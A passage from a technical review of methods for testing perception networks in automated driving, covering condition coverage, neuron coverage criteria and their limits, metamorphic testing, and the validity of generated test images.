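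Pair coverage can also miss failures that need three conditions at once. The smallest set of images that covers every pair in the A9 categories has nine images. These contain at most 90 of the 134 possible triples, leaving at least 44 untested. To address this, Hawkins' team asked experts for difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and added them to the verification data.

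The choice of categories also changes what full coverage guarantees, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for tests of models that answer questions about images. In the stop-sign case, an engineer could merge rain and fog into one weather category with 16 values. The number of pairs would rise from 183 to 271, and covering them all would cover every three-way combination of rain, fog and one other feature. Two teams that both report 100% pair coverage may therefore have tested quite different combinations of conditions.

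*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulated driving tests, adds categories for risk, behaviour and type of failure. It combines coverage of single values with coverage of pairs in one weighted score, which is convenient for ranking test sets. But as with mean average precision, a good result on one part can hide a bad result on the other.

### Labelling the conditions automatically

All of these measures need images with condition labels, and most data sets have few. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) recovers some labels from outside sources. Kroth and colleagues take the GPS positions in a data set and look up the roads in OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. They found four roundabouts in nuScenes and ten in TruckScenes, a data set recorded from a truck. Their target area, within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt, has 33 roundabouts that trucks can use.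 The map also shows where to drive to record more. Weather is harder to recover because data sets rarely describe it precisely. The historical weather service they use estimates it from models, so it may report rain when the road was dry.

Other groups use AI models that process images. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) label 68 kinds of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. They trained a vision-language model on scenes labelled through an expert-designed, largely automated program, then used the model's labels to train a much smaller one that works on data the car's perception software has already computed. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene, the large model 69 seconds and the small one 7 seconds. On 2,000 test scenes, the small model missed about a fifth of the conflicts (recall 0.79), and nearly a fifth of its positive labels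 were wrong (average precision 0.82).

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on 232 road and weather conditions, with ten images of each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised the main condition in 73% of the images. GPT-4o's recall rose from 40% with a plain list of labels to 73% when the researchers split the task among five "experts" and prescribed the reasoning steps. They consider the models good enough for offline work under human supervision, but not for use on their own in a car. Both models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

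For coverage, a false label is worse than a missed one because it hides a gap in the data, whereas a missed label makes the team collect an image it didn't need. Suppose a labelling model wrongly reports heavy rain in 0.1% of 52,000 images. The data set would then appear to contain 52 images of heavy rain even if it had none. People should therefore check the images in the rarest combinations of conditions by hand, which takes little time because there are few of them.

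### How often conditions occur

Coverage shows whether a condition is present, but not whether its share of the data matches its share of driving. Stefani and colleagues, who work on collision avoidance for aircraft, call the first property completeness and the second representativeness. The European aviation regulator requires both. To measure representativeness, they compare the target share P of each value with its share Q in the data, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

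D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

D is zero if the shares match. They suggest calling a D below 0.05 excellent, one from 0.05 to 0.15 good and one of 0.5 or more a failure. They reject the more familiar chi-squared test because even trivial differences become statistically significant in large data sets.

This measure can't replace a coverage check. Suppose heavy rain makes up 1% of the target and the data contains none. Stefani and colleagues replace a share of zero with one in a million to keep the result finite, so D is about 0.08, which counts as good. Their procedure also checks completeness, but only after representativeness, because adding data to correct the shares changes which combinations are present.

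The two aims conflict. If a test set matches how often each condition occurs on the road, it contains little heavy rain, but if it has equal numbers of each condition, its average score doesn't describe real driving. A tester can measure the error rate in each condition separately, then weight the rates by how often the conditions occur on the road. For example, if a network misses signs in 20% of frames in heavy rain and 2% otherwise, its average miss rate is 11% on a test set that is half heavy rain. If heavy rain accounts for 1% of driving, the weighted rate is 2.2%. That meets the 5% limit in the stop-sign requirement, but the 20% miss rate may still be a reason to exclude heavy rain from the ODD.

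## Measuring how much of the network a test set exercises

A data set can contain every listed driving condition and still leave parts of the network unused. To find those parts, researchers adapted code coverage from ordinary software testing, where a tool records which lines of a program the tests have run. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) notes that a European space standard requires tests to run every statement of the most critical software.

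For a neural network, code coverage is almost worthless, because every image passes through the same multiplications and additions. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of their networks but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron n is covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T:

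neuron coverage = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / number of neurons

Pei and colleagues illustrate the danger of low coverage with a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. Random tests rarely include a clown, so they rarely activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" together, and an error on clowns goes unnoticed. But neuron coverage does not reveal this gap, because a red car activates one of the two neurons and an ordinary face activates the other, so both count as covered.

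### Two images, 100% coverage and an untested error

Take a sign classifier with four neurons. Each outputs 1 if it finds its feature (a red surface, an eight-sided outline, a blue surface or a round outline) and 0 otherwise. The classifier reports a stop sign if the following score is above zero:

score = 2 × red + eight-sided − blue − round

| Image | Red | Eight-sided | Blue | Round | Score | Output |
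|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Stop sign (correct) |
| "Turn right", a white arrow on a blue disc | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | Other sign (correct) |
| "No entry", a red disc | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stop sign (wrong) |

The first two images activate all four neurons, and the classifier gets both right. A tester who stops at 100% neuron coverage never tries a red disc, so they don't find out that the classifier gets every red disc wrong.

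### Finer ways to count

Ma and colleagues replaced the single threshold with ranges. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. k-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the test outputs reach:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k × number of neurons)

Boundary coverage counts outputs beyond the range, where the network is in unfamiliar territory:

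boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so if any training image left it at zero, no input can push it below the range seen in training. If this is true of every neuron, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts only the upper side of the range in its definition, so two tools may report different figures under the same name.

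Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion for testing the conditions in a decision. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons if they switch the earlier neuron on or off, leave every other neuron in its layer as it was, and switch the later neuron:

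sign-sign coverage = pairs covered / pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

A companion criterion, value-sign coverage, covers cases where changes in the earlier layer's values make the later neuron switch, even though no neuron in the earlier layer switches. Both criteria require a lot of computation because even two layers of 1,000 neurons each form a million pairs. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, left sign-sign coverage out of their comparison because they could not compute it for modern networks.

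The neuron pair coverage in nn-dependability-kit looks at pairs within one layer. Cheng and colleagues count the on-off combinations that appear for every choice of k neurons in a layer of c neurons:

neuron k-activation coverage = combinations found / (C(c, k) × 2^k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons from c. For pairs in a layer of 256 neurons, the denominator is 130,560, while the whole layer has 2^256 patterns. Cheng and colleagues recommend measuring layers close to the output, where neurons respond to high-level features. The toolkit can also generate traffic-sign images that raise the score.

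For the sign classifier, with a training range of 0 to 1 for each neuron, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | After the first two images | After adding "no entry" |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 4/4 (100%) | 4/4 (100%) |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 10 | 8/40 (20%) | 8/40 (20%) |
| Boundary coverage | 0/8 (0%) | 0/8 (0%) |
| Sign-sign coverage, neurons to score | 0/4 (0%) | 0/4 (0%) |
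| Neuron pair coverage | 12/24 (50%) | 16/24 (67%) |

Only pair coverage rises when the tester adds the image that exposes the error. Pair coverage can never reach 100% in this example, because no sign is both eight-sided and round. Engineers can exclude impossible combinations of driving conditions, but they usually can't do the same for neurons, because nobody knows what most neurons respond to.

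### Surprise adequacy

In 2019 Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed measuring how unlike the training data an input's activations are, which they called surprise adequacy. They record the outputs of a layer's neurons for each training image, then do the same for the new image and compare. One version estimates how probable the new activations are, given those from training. Another is a ratio of distances:

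surprise = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new image's activations to those of the nearest training image in the class the network chose, and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest one in any other class. If a is 2 and b is 4, the surprise is 0.5. A value well above 1 means the new image is much further from the chosen class than that class is from the nearest other class.

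Surprise coverage turns this into a percentage. The tester picks a maximum surprise, divides the range from zero to that maximum into equal buckets, and calculates the percentage of buckets that contain at least one test image. A high score requires both ordinary and strange images, but it also depends on the chosen maximum. Surprise coverage is slow to compute because it involves comparing each test image with all the training images. Yuan and colleagues needed over 12 hours to compute it for one test set from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the simpler criteria took minutes.

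### Does higher coverage predict more faults?

Neuron coverage often doesn't differ between good and bad test sets, and when it doesn't, it can't predict anything. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites experiments by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons. When Sekhon and Fleming tested LeNet-1, a very small network that reads handwritten digits, two inputs were enough, and they kept finding errors after coverage had reached 100%. Coverage doesn't always rise that quickly. Ten random inputs reached an average of 30.5% across three such networks, and the figure also depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated.

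The early evidence in favour of coverage came from adversarial examples, images that an attacker alters slightly to make the network err. Ma and colleagues found that adding them to ordinary test images raised coverage scores, and concluded that higher coverage potentially means a higher chance of finding defects. Yuan and colleagues found that the alteration itself can raise coverage, even when it causes no errors. They altered 1,000 images in the same way but without changing the network's answers. With one of two attack methods, these images raised boundary coverage by 3.3 percentage points on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, whereas 10,000 ordinary test images did not raise it at all.

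Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tested natural images, using four data sets and five networks. They grouped the misclassified images by their features and the type of error, and counted each group as one fault, since several images may fail for the same reason. Coverage did not correlate with the number of faults in a test set.

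What did correlate was the diversity of the images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues pass each image through a separate, ready-made network that describes it as a list of features. These lists form the rows of a matrix V, and the diversity of the set is

G = det(V Vᵀ)

G is the squared volume that the rows span. For two images whose lists have length 1 and differ by an angle θ, G is sin²θ, which is 1 if the lists are at right angles and 0.03 if they are 10 degrees apart. Calculating G doesn't require access to the network under test, which helps a carmaker that buys the network from a supplier. But the score is the same for every network, so it can't be used to find the weaknesses of a particular one.

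Aghababaeyan and colleagues also explain why the analogy with code fails for neural networks. Testers rely on code coverage because they assume that inputs that run the same code will succeed or fail together. In a network, all images that switch the same ReLU neurons on and off go through the same linear formula, but the border between two classes can still divide that group. A correct result on one image is therefore little evidence that the network will classify the others correctly.

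Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a larger study of whether coverage correlates with robustness. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or small photographs, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each method, which gave them 100 networks. For each network, they measured its robustness and the coverage that a standard test set achieved. One robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer.

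Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they agree on every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Between the rankings by neuron coverage and by CLEVER score, τ ranged from −0.16 to −0.29, a weak correlation in the wrong direction. Ignoring ties, this means that the network with the higher coverage was the less robust of the two in about 58% to 65% of pairs.

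This result counts against using coverage as a sign of a good network. It is weaker evidence about test sets, because Dong and colleagues varied the networks and kept the test images the same. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested more directly whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults, and found that they do not for natural images.

### A criterion for whole layers

Yuan and colleagues blame the failures on treating neurons as separate units, when those in a layer work together. Their alternative, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread and how they vary together. For a layer of m neurons it averages the absolute covariances of all pairs, including each neuron with itself:

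NLC of a layer = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The network's NLC is the sum of the values for its layers. To test NLC, Yuan and colleagues compared 10,000 different photographs with 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs. On ResNet50, the noisy copies raised k-multisection coverage (with ten sections) by 40.0 percentage points above the level reached with the training data, while the different photographs raised it by only 8.9. The different photographs increased NLC more, by 1.03 compared with 0.05 for the noisy copies.

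*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, January 2026) argued that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, who co-wrote it, had proposed a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but the paper's main objections are easy to check by hand. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, which lowers the score.

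Yuan and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they update the score only when it rises, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tester runs +5 and −5 first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so NLC hardly reflects the rest of the network. And because NLC has no maximum, a tester can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing.

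Kim and colleagues also dispute the comparison with noisy copies, because images that look alike to a person can produce very different activations in the network. That objection is weaker for driving. Noise may expose a fragile network, but 10,000 noisy copies of 100 street scenes contain only the pedestrians in the original 100.

### Does coverage help generate useful tests?

A coverage score that can't rank finished test sets might still help a program search for new test images. Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore for such searches and used it to find thousands of errors in 15 networks. But they can't credit coverage alone for this, because the program also searched directly for images on which several networks disagreed.

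Yuan and colleagues compared different guides for the same search. Their program started with 1,000 test images, altered them repeatedly (by changing the brightness or blurring them, for example), and kept an altered image if it raised the chosen score. The search ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours. For ResNet50 they report these numbers of misclassified images among those the program kept:

| Guide | Small photographs (CIFAR10) | ImageNet |
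|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Boundary coverage | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Surprise coverage (ratio) | 743 of 889 | 24 of 31 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

Searches guided by neuron coverage gave a higher proportion of errors than random changes did, but far fewer errors in total, because few alterations activate a neuron that no earlier image had activated. NLC gave both the highest proportion and the highest total. The comparison with random changes is not quite fair, since Yuan and colleagues limited the size of the alterations in the guided searches but not in the random one. Another limitation is that the table counts misclassified images, many of which may share a cause. Even so, Kim and colleagues, who reject NLC as a coverage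 criterion, consider this experiment properly designed and agree that NLC can guide a search.

Other results are less encouraging. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural images and can even coincide with finding fewer faults. An unnatural image is a poor test for a car because a failure on it may never matter on the road. Dong and colleagues retrained networks on adversarial examples and found that networks whose examples had added more coverage did not become more robust than the others. For one criterion, added coverage and robustness were negatively correlated.

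### What remains useful

Defenders of these measures can point to uses that do not depend on predicting faults, such as choosing which images to label. A test fleet records far more images than people can label, and one that produces unusual activations is probably more useful to label than another image of ordinary motorway driving. In 2020 Kim, Yoo and others published an industrial case study on using surprise adequacy to cut labelling costs for autonomous driving. The case is weaker for criteria that count neurons. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that ranking test images by such coverage was neither effective nor efficient.

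Another use of these measures is comparing test sets. Ma and colleagues found that the usual test images rarely push neurons beyond the range of values they produced in training, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. Kim and colleagues advise comparing a test set only with an enlarged version of itself, because it is then clear which of the two is stronger.

Measuring coverage also identifies neurons that never respond. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every training and test image, it has not affected any result so far, and its effect is unknown if something on the road activates it. Engineers can remove the neuron, or search for an image that activates it and see what the network does. If training images activate a neuron but no test image does, the test set is probably missing something that the training data contains.

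### Coverage of a driving network

Most of this evidence comes from networks that assign one label to a small image. The driving networks in the DeepXplore study output a steering angle and had between 844 and 1,560 neurons. For their 2026 critique, Kim and colleagues used three image classifiers, the newest of which dates from 2018. These experiments do not show whether coverage predicts the errors of an object detector or of a transformer, the design behind many recent perception networks.

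An image network applies each of its filters at many positions in the picture, but the usual tools count a filter as one neuron, which is how Yuan and colleagues get only 26,570 neurons for ResNet50. Someone testing a detector therefore also has to decide how to combine a filter's outputs from all those positions. If the tool averages them, a distant pedestrian barely changes the result. If it takes the maximum, almost any busy street will activate most of the filters, and coverage will saturate even sooner.

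In a safety argument, a coverage percentage can support a claim about the tests but not one about the network's error rate. For example, a team could report that its test images activated 98% of the neurons in the last hidden layer at a threshold of 0.5, and that engineers investigated the other 2%. The claim has to include the layer and threshold, because a different choice could give 60% instead of 98%. The studies don't show how to convert this percentage into a probability of missing a stop sign. Even with 100% coverage, a team still has to test its network on at least 59 different signs to check the 5% limit on misses.

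## Testing with altered and generated images

A test fleet can drive for months without encountering a stop sign in thick fog. Testers can instead add fog to an existing photograph, or create the scene with a generative model, and check whether the network still detects the sign.

Someone then has to decide what the right answer is for each new image. Only the original photographs have labels, and labelling thousands of new images would use up much of the time saved. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

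### Tests that need no new labels

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change when the input does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, give the example of a program that calculates sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 can still check that the result for −0.7 is the same number with the opposite sign. For a network, the rule links a change T to the image with a change S to the output:

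network(T(image)) = S(network(image))

Adding haze to a picture should not change the network's output, because a stop sign in haze is still a stop sign. Shifting the picture 20 pixels to the right should shift every predicted box by the same amount. Some plausible rules are wrong, such as expecting a sign's label to stay the same when the picture is mirrored, which turns "keep left" into "keep right". Zhang and colleagues expect roughly the same steering angle on a snowy road as on a clear one. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) excludes such changes because a slippery road may need a different angle.

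A metamorphic test detects only inconsistent outputs. A network that misses a pedestrian both in clear air and in haze passes the test, so testers should start from images that the network gets right.

Differential testing instead runs several networks on the same image and reports any disagreement. DeepXplore, by Pei and colleagues, does this, using the networks' gradients to calculate which pixel changes will make their answers differ. But as *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out, a disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong. A majority vote among three or more networks helps only if they make different mistakes, and Gottschalk and colleagues found that the errors of paired networks were strongly correlated. Most of the tools below use metamorphic relations, which need only one network.

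### Measuring the loss

The basic test is to choose a change and its strength, apply it to every image in the test set, and compare the new outputs with the old ones. nn-dependability-kit automates this and gives the result as "perturbation loss". Its example alters a picture of an "end of no overtaking zone" sign in seven ways. The network's confidence is 100% on the original picture. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, cuts this to 16.6%, a loss of 83.4 percentage points, and the network classifies the image as a different sign.

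The kit gives the average and maximum loss for each change across the whole data set. Cheng and colleagues found a maximum loss close to zero for haze and fog, but concluded that the network needed to become more robust to snow and the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel slightly to increase the error.

In their metrics paper, Cheng and colleagues define a stricter version, which takes the most harmful change for each image before averaging. They show a photograph of a car for which the attack causes the largest drop of three changes, from 0.91 to 0.69, so this image contributes 0.22. Three invented signs show how the versions differ:

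| Sign | Original confidence | With haze | With noise | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 98% | 17% | 83 |
| B | 95% | 60% | 93% | 35 |
| C | 99% | 97% | 98% | 2 |
| Average loss (points) | | 13 | 29 | 40 |

The stricter average is higher because haze and noise harm different signs. Neither average measures how often the network is wrong. Sign B loses 35 points to haze but the network still identifies it correctly, while a drop from 52% to 48% could change the answer. To check a safety requirement, testers should count the missed signs at each strength of haze or noise and find the strength at which the requirement fails.

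This works best if the strength has a physical unit. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how researchers created the data set Foggy Cityscapes by adding fog to clear street photographs with the Koschmieder model. The model mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog:

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, both in metres. For a stop sign 80 metres away, t is 0.30 at a visibility of 200 metres, 0.09 at 100 metres and 0.008 at 50 metres. Suppose a network misses 3% of signs when visibility is 200 metres and 8% when it is 100 metres. Its miss rate then exceeds the 5% limit somewhere between those two visibilities, and the manufacturer could exclude visibility below 200 metres from the operational design domain (ODD).

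The strength settings in generative tools rarely correspond to anything an engineer could measure on a road. For example, *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with a "transformation strength" of 0.2.

### Strengths between the tested ones

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested brightness by adding 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 to every pixel. Passing at all ten strengths proves nothing about the strengths in between. Take a network with two ReLU neurons whose score for the correct sign depends on the added brightness b, and which gets the sign right if the score is above zero:

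score = ReLU(b − 45) + ReLU(45 − b) − 2

The score is 3 at b = 40 and b = 50, so the network passes both tests. At b = 45 the score is −2, and the network gets the sign wrong.

Smaller steps narrow the gaps between tested strengths but don't close them, so only a formal proof can cover a whole range. Gaussian noise leaves a gap even at a single strength, because the test uses only one of a vast number of random patterns. Combining changes also multiplies the number of tests. Seven changes with ten strengths each can combine in ten million ways.

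### Covering part of the image

The kit's interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity also use altered images. Both count the hot positions, where covering a patch of the image pushes the confidence below a threshold. Precision is the share of hot positions that lie on the object, and sensitivity is the share of the object that is hot. High sensitivity is bad because the network can miss an object when a small part of it is hidden, for example behind a lamp post. In one street photograph, Cheng and colleagues found that most of the hot positions for a red car lay on the car, but many of those for a person in front of it lay elsewhere. When many hot positions lie outside an object, they recommend adding images of that kind of object in other surroundings. If the same part of an object, such as a person's head, is hot in many images, they recommend testing with that part hidden.

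Calculating either metric requires an outline of each object's exact shape, not just a box around it. The results also depend on the patch size and the threshold. If no patch pushes the confidence below the threshold, there are no hot positions and interpretation precision is 0/0, so the most robust detections get no score.

### From image filters to generative models

Tian and colleagues tested three networks from a competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network calculates a steering angle from camera images. DeepTest blurs, rotates or brightens the images, adds rain or fog with Photoshop filters, and searches for combinations that raise neuron coverage. It reports a fault if

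squared error on the altered image > λ × average squared error on the originals

With its tolerance λ set to 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 faults. Tian and colleagues checked them by eye and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms. But 4,112 of the faults came from a single network in artificial fog, so the total may largely reflect one weakness in that network or a poor fog filter. The total also depends on the tolerance, since raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the faults reported in rain from 6,133 to 63.

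The rule also permits larger deviations for less accurate networks, because it scales with their ordinary error. Based on the error figures in the paper, λ = 5 permits a deviation of about 14 degrees for Chauffeur and about 18 degrees for Epoch, the least accurate of the three networks.

Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's images look unreal. They pointed out that its rain is just lines drawn over the picture, whereas real rain also wets the lens and blurs the view. For DeepRoad they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. They trained it on fine-weather driving footage and YouTube videos of snow and heavy rain, then used it to convert the fine-weather images into snowy and rainy ones. They judged the realism of the results only by eye.

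In artificial rain, DeepRoad found these numbers of images on which the steering angle changed by more than the tolerance:

| Network | Tolerance 10° | Tolerance 40° |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's result is odd because every failure exceeds 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier images. The image generator may also be a cause. Autumn calculates the motion between frames, so if the generator converts each frame separately, Autumn could treat small differences between the converted frames as motion. Even a real change in steering angle for one image doesn't show that the car would leave its lane. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note more generally, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, that tests of a model's accuracy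 give limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

Other tools search for failures directly. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five of them and asked 220 people to say what the images showed. An image is valid if people recognise it as belonging to the task at all. It keeps its label if they still see the original class. The table gives the results for photographs of house numbers, which are small pictures of standard symbols and in that respect resemble traffic signs:

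| Tool | What it alters | Valid | Label kept, among valid images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (adapted) | Brightness, or patches of pixels | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding faint noise | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative network | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad | The compressed code from which a generative network builds the image | 90% | 9% | 8% |
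| DeepJanus | A line drawing of the digit | 61% | 9% | 5% |

All of these images were counted as failures of the network, but only those in the last column show real errors. Sinvad, for example, turned a 5 into what people read as a 1, so a network that read it as a 1 was right. The true shares may be even lower, because Riccio and Tonella left out images on which their two raters disagreed, including about a quarter to a third of the house numbers. But on photographs of pizza, at least 83% of the valid images kept their label with every tool tested.

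*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) tests newer generators with a common search method. The search makes 25 variants of an image's code and keeps the ten with the smallest margin between the classifier's confidence in the correct class and in the next best. It then recombines and alters these for up to 250 rounds. The newest generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text description. With small alterations, 65 of 71 failures on pizza images were valid and kept their label, compared with 39 of 86 on teddy bear images. With larger alterations, only 4 of 95 failures on house number images were valid and kept their label, so a more advanced generator doesn't guarantee valid tests for small images of symbols.

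Baresi and colleagues used diffusion models to change the scenery in a driving simulator while keeping the road the same. They compared three methods: editing the whole image by written instruction, repainting everything except the road, and repainting followed by a refinement of the whole image. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, and repainting produced the highest share. In 108 simulated drives, four lane-keeping networks left the lane or hit something 600 times. Instruction editing, which raters found the least realistic, accounted for 411 of these failures. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic images may mislead the networks, and note that these images are also further from the training data.

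Newer tools constrain the generator less. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) keeps the car in a photograph and redraws its surroundings, steering the diffusion model towards scenes in which a detector misses the car. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a driving world model, a network that generates video of how a road scene continues. People rated 118 of its tests for consistency with the original, and 64.5% scored above neutral. Some raters complained of blurry, unnaturally smooth pictures, which *AutoMT* attributes to the world model.

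### Checking that a generated image is a fair test

Invalid images can be more common among a network's failures than among all the generated images. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which combines diffusion and language models, people correctly classified 99.7% of a random sample of 300 images. Among the images that the network got wrong, they considered only 82.7% valid. The network fails more often on invalid images, so a search for failures also collects them. Testers should therefore check whether the images that cause failures are valid.

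Ratings of realism are a weaker check. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) reports that 100 people rated its simulated lane images 3.89 on average and real ones 3.98. But in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, an experiment with 50,444 participants, Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025) found that how well people spot generated images depends on how long they look and how complex the scene is. Someone who looks only briefly at a busy street may miss a lane marking that leads nowhere.

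Automatic checks often measure how far an image lies from the training data. A network compresses and reconstructs the image, and a large reconstruction error marks it as invalid. Riccio and Tonella found that such checks agreed with people 78% of the time. On photographs of everyday objects, the checks accepted everything, including Sinvad images that people saw as incoherent patches. They also rejected almost all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, although people could read most of them. Wrongly rejecting images is the more serious error when testing a car. If the training data has no heavy rain, such a check may reject realistic images of it, which the test should include. These checks also cannot detect when an alteration has turned a 5 into a 1.

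Baresi and colleagues check more specifically whether the road has the same outline before and after the change. They compared this check with human judgement on 87 pairs of images. The check accepted 51 pairs, of which people considered 3 (6%) invalid, and wrongly rejected 16 of the 64 valid pairs. For a sign detector, the equivalent would be to check that the sign keeps its shape and symbol.

*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) runs an existing driving network on generated and original versions of the same scenes and finds only small differences in most perception scores. This is useful evidence for ordinary scenes, but rare scenes often have no original to compare with.

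### Whether failures carry over to real images

Even when the images are valid and realistic, test results may not match what happens on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways a simulated test can mislead engineers. A simulation that is milder than reality gives them false confidence, and artefacts cause false alarms, so they spend time on faults that the real system doesn't have.

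*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested the link directly, using networks that assign a class to every pixel. It compares their scores on artificially altered images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlations across networks were:

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
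|---|---|---|
| Average of all changes | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The artificial snow looks different from real snow, yet it predicts performance best. The frost filter predicts performance in real fog better than the fog filter does. How real an image looks is evidently separate from how well it predicts real performance, so a high realism rating from human judges isn't enough to show that a test is useful.

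*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes a similar comparison and concludes that researchers do not need to photograph difficult conditions. That conclusion is too strong for a carmaker whose ODD includes fog, because a correlation of 0.349 explains only about 12% of the variation between networks. A high correlation also does not mean that networks lose the same amount of accuracy in both tests. If every network lost six times as much accuracy in real fog as in artificial fog, the correlation would be perfect, but the artificial test would still be far too easy.

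Some researchers calibrate artificial weather against real photographs. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, adjusts its rain and snow until certain image statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles for real bad-weather photographs. The paper acknowledges that this checks the images' appearance, not whether the results carry over to real bad weather.

A more convincing test is to recreate the failure in reality. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) does this for pictures of car interiors. The researchers reconstruct a failed scene and check whether the model gives a consistent description. Testers can easily rearrange luggage in a car, but they can't produce thick fog at a particular junction. Real test sets for such weather are small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images. If these were independent, a network with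 at most one miss among them would meet the 5% limit with 95% confidence, but showing a 1% limit at the same confidence would take at least 299 images.

### Retraining on the failures

Testers often add the failures they find to the training data. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on two thirds of a set of images with artificial rain and fog and tested it on the rest. Its average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it also improved slightly on the original images. But the same filters produced the training and test images, so this is weak evidence that retraining helps in real weather.

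Baresi and colleagues provide better evidence. They retrained their networks on images from the diffusion models and tested them in the simulator's own weather, which is rendered without those models. Failures fell by 35.2% on average, and by as much as 81.7% in fog. The improvement therefore carried over from one kind of artificial image to another, though the experiment included no real weather.

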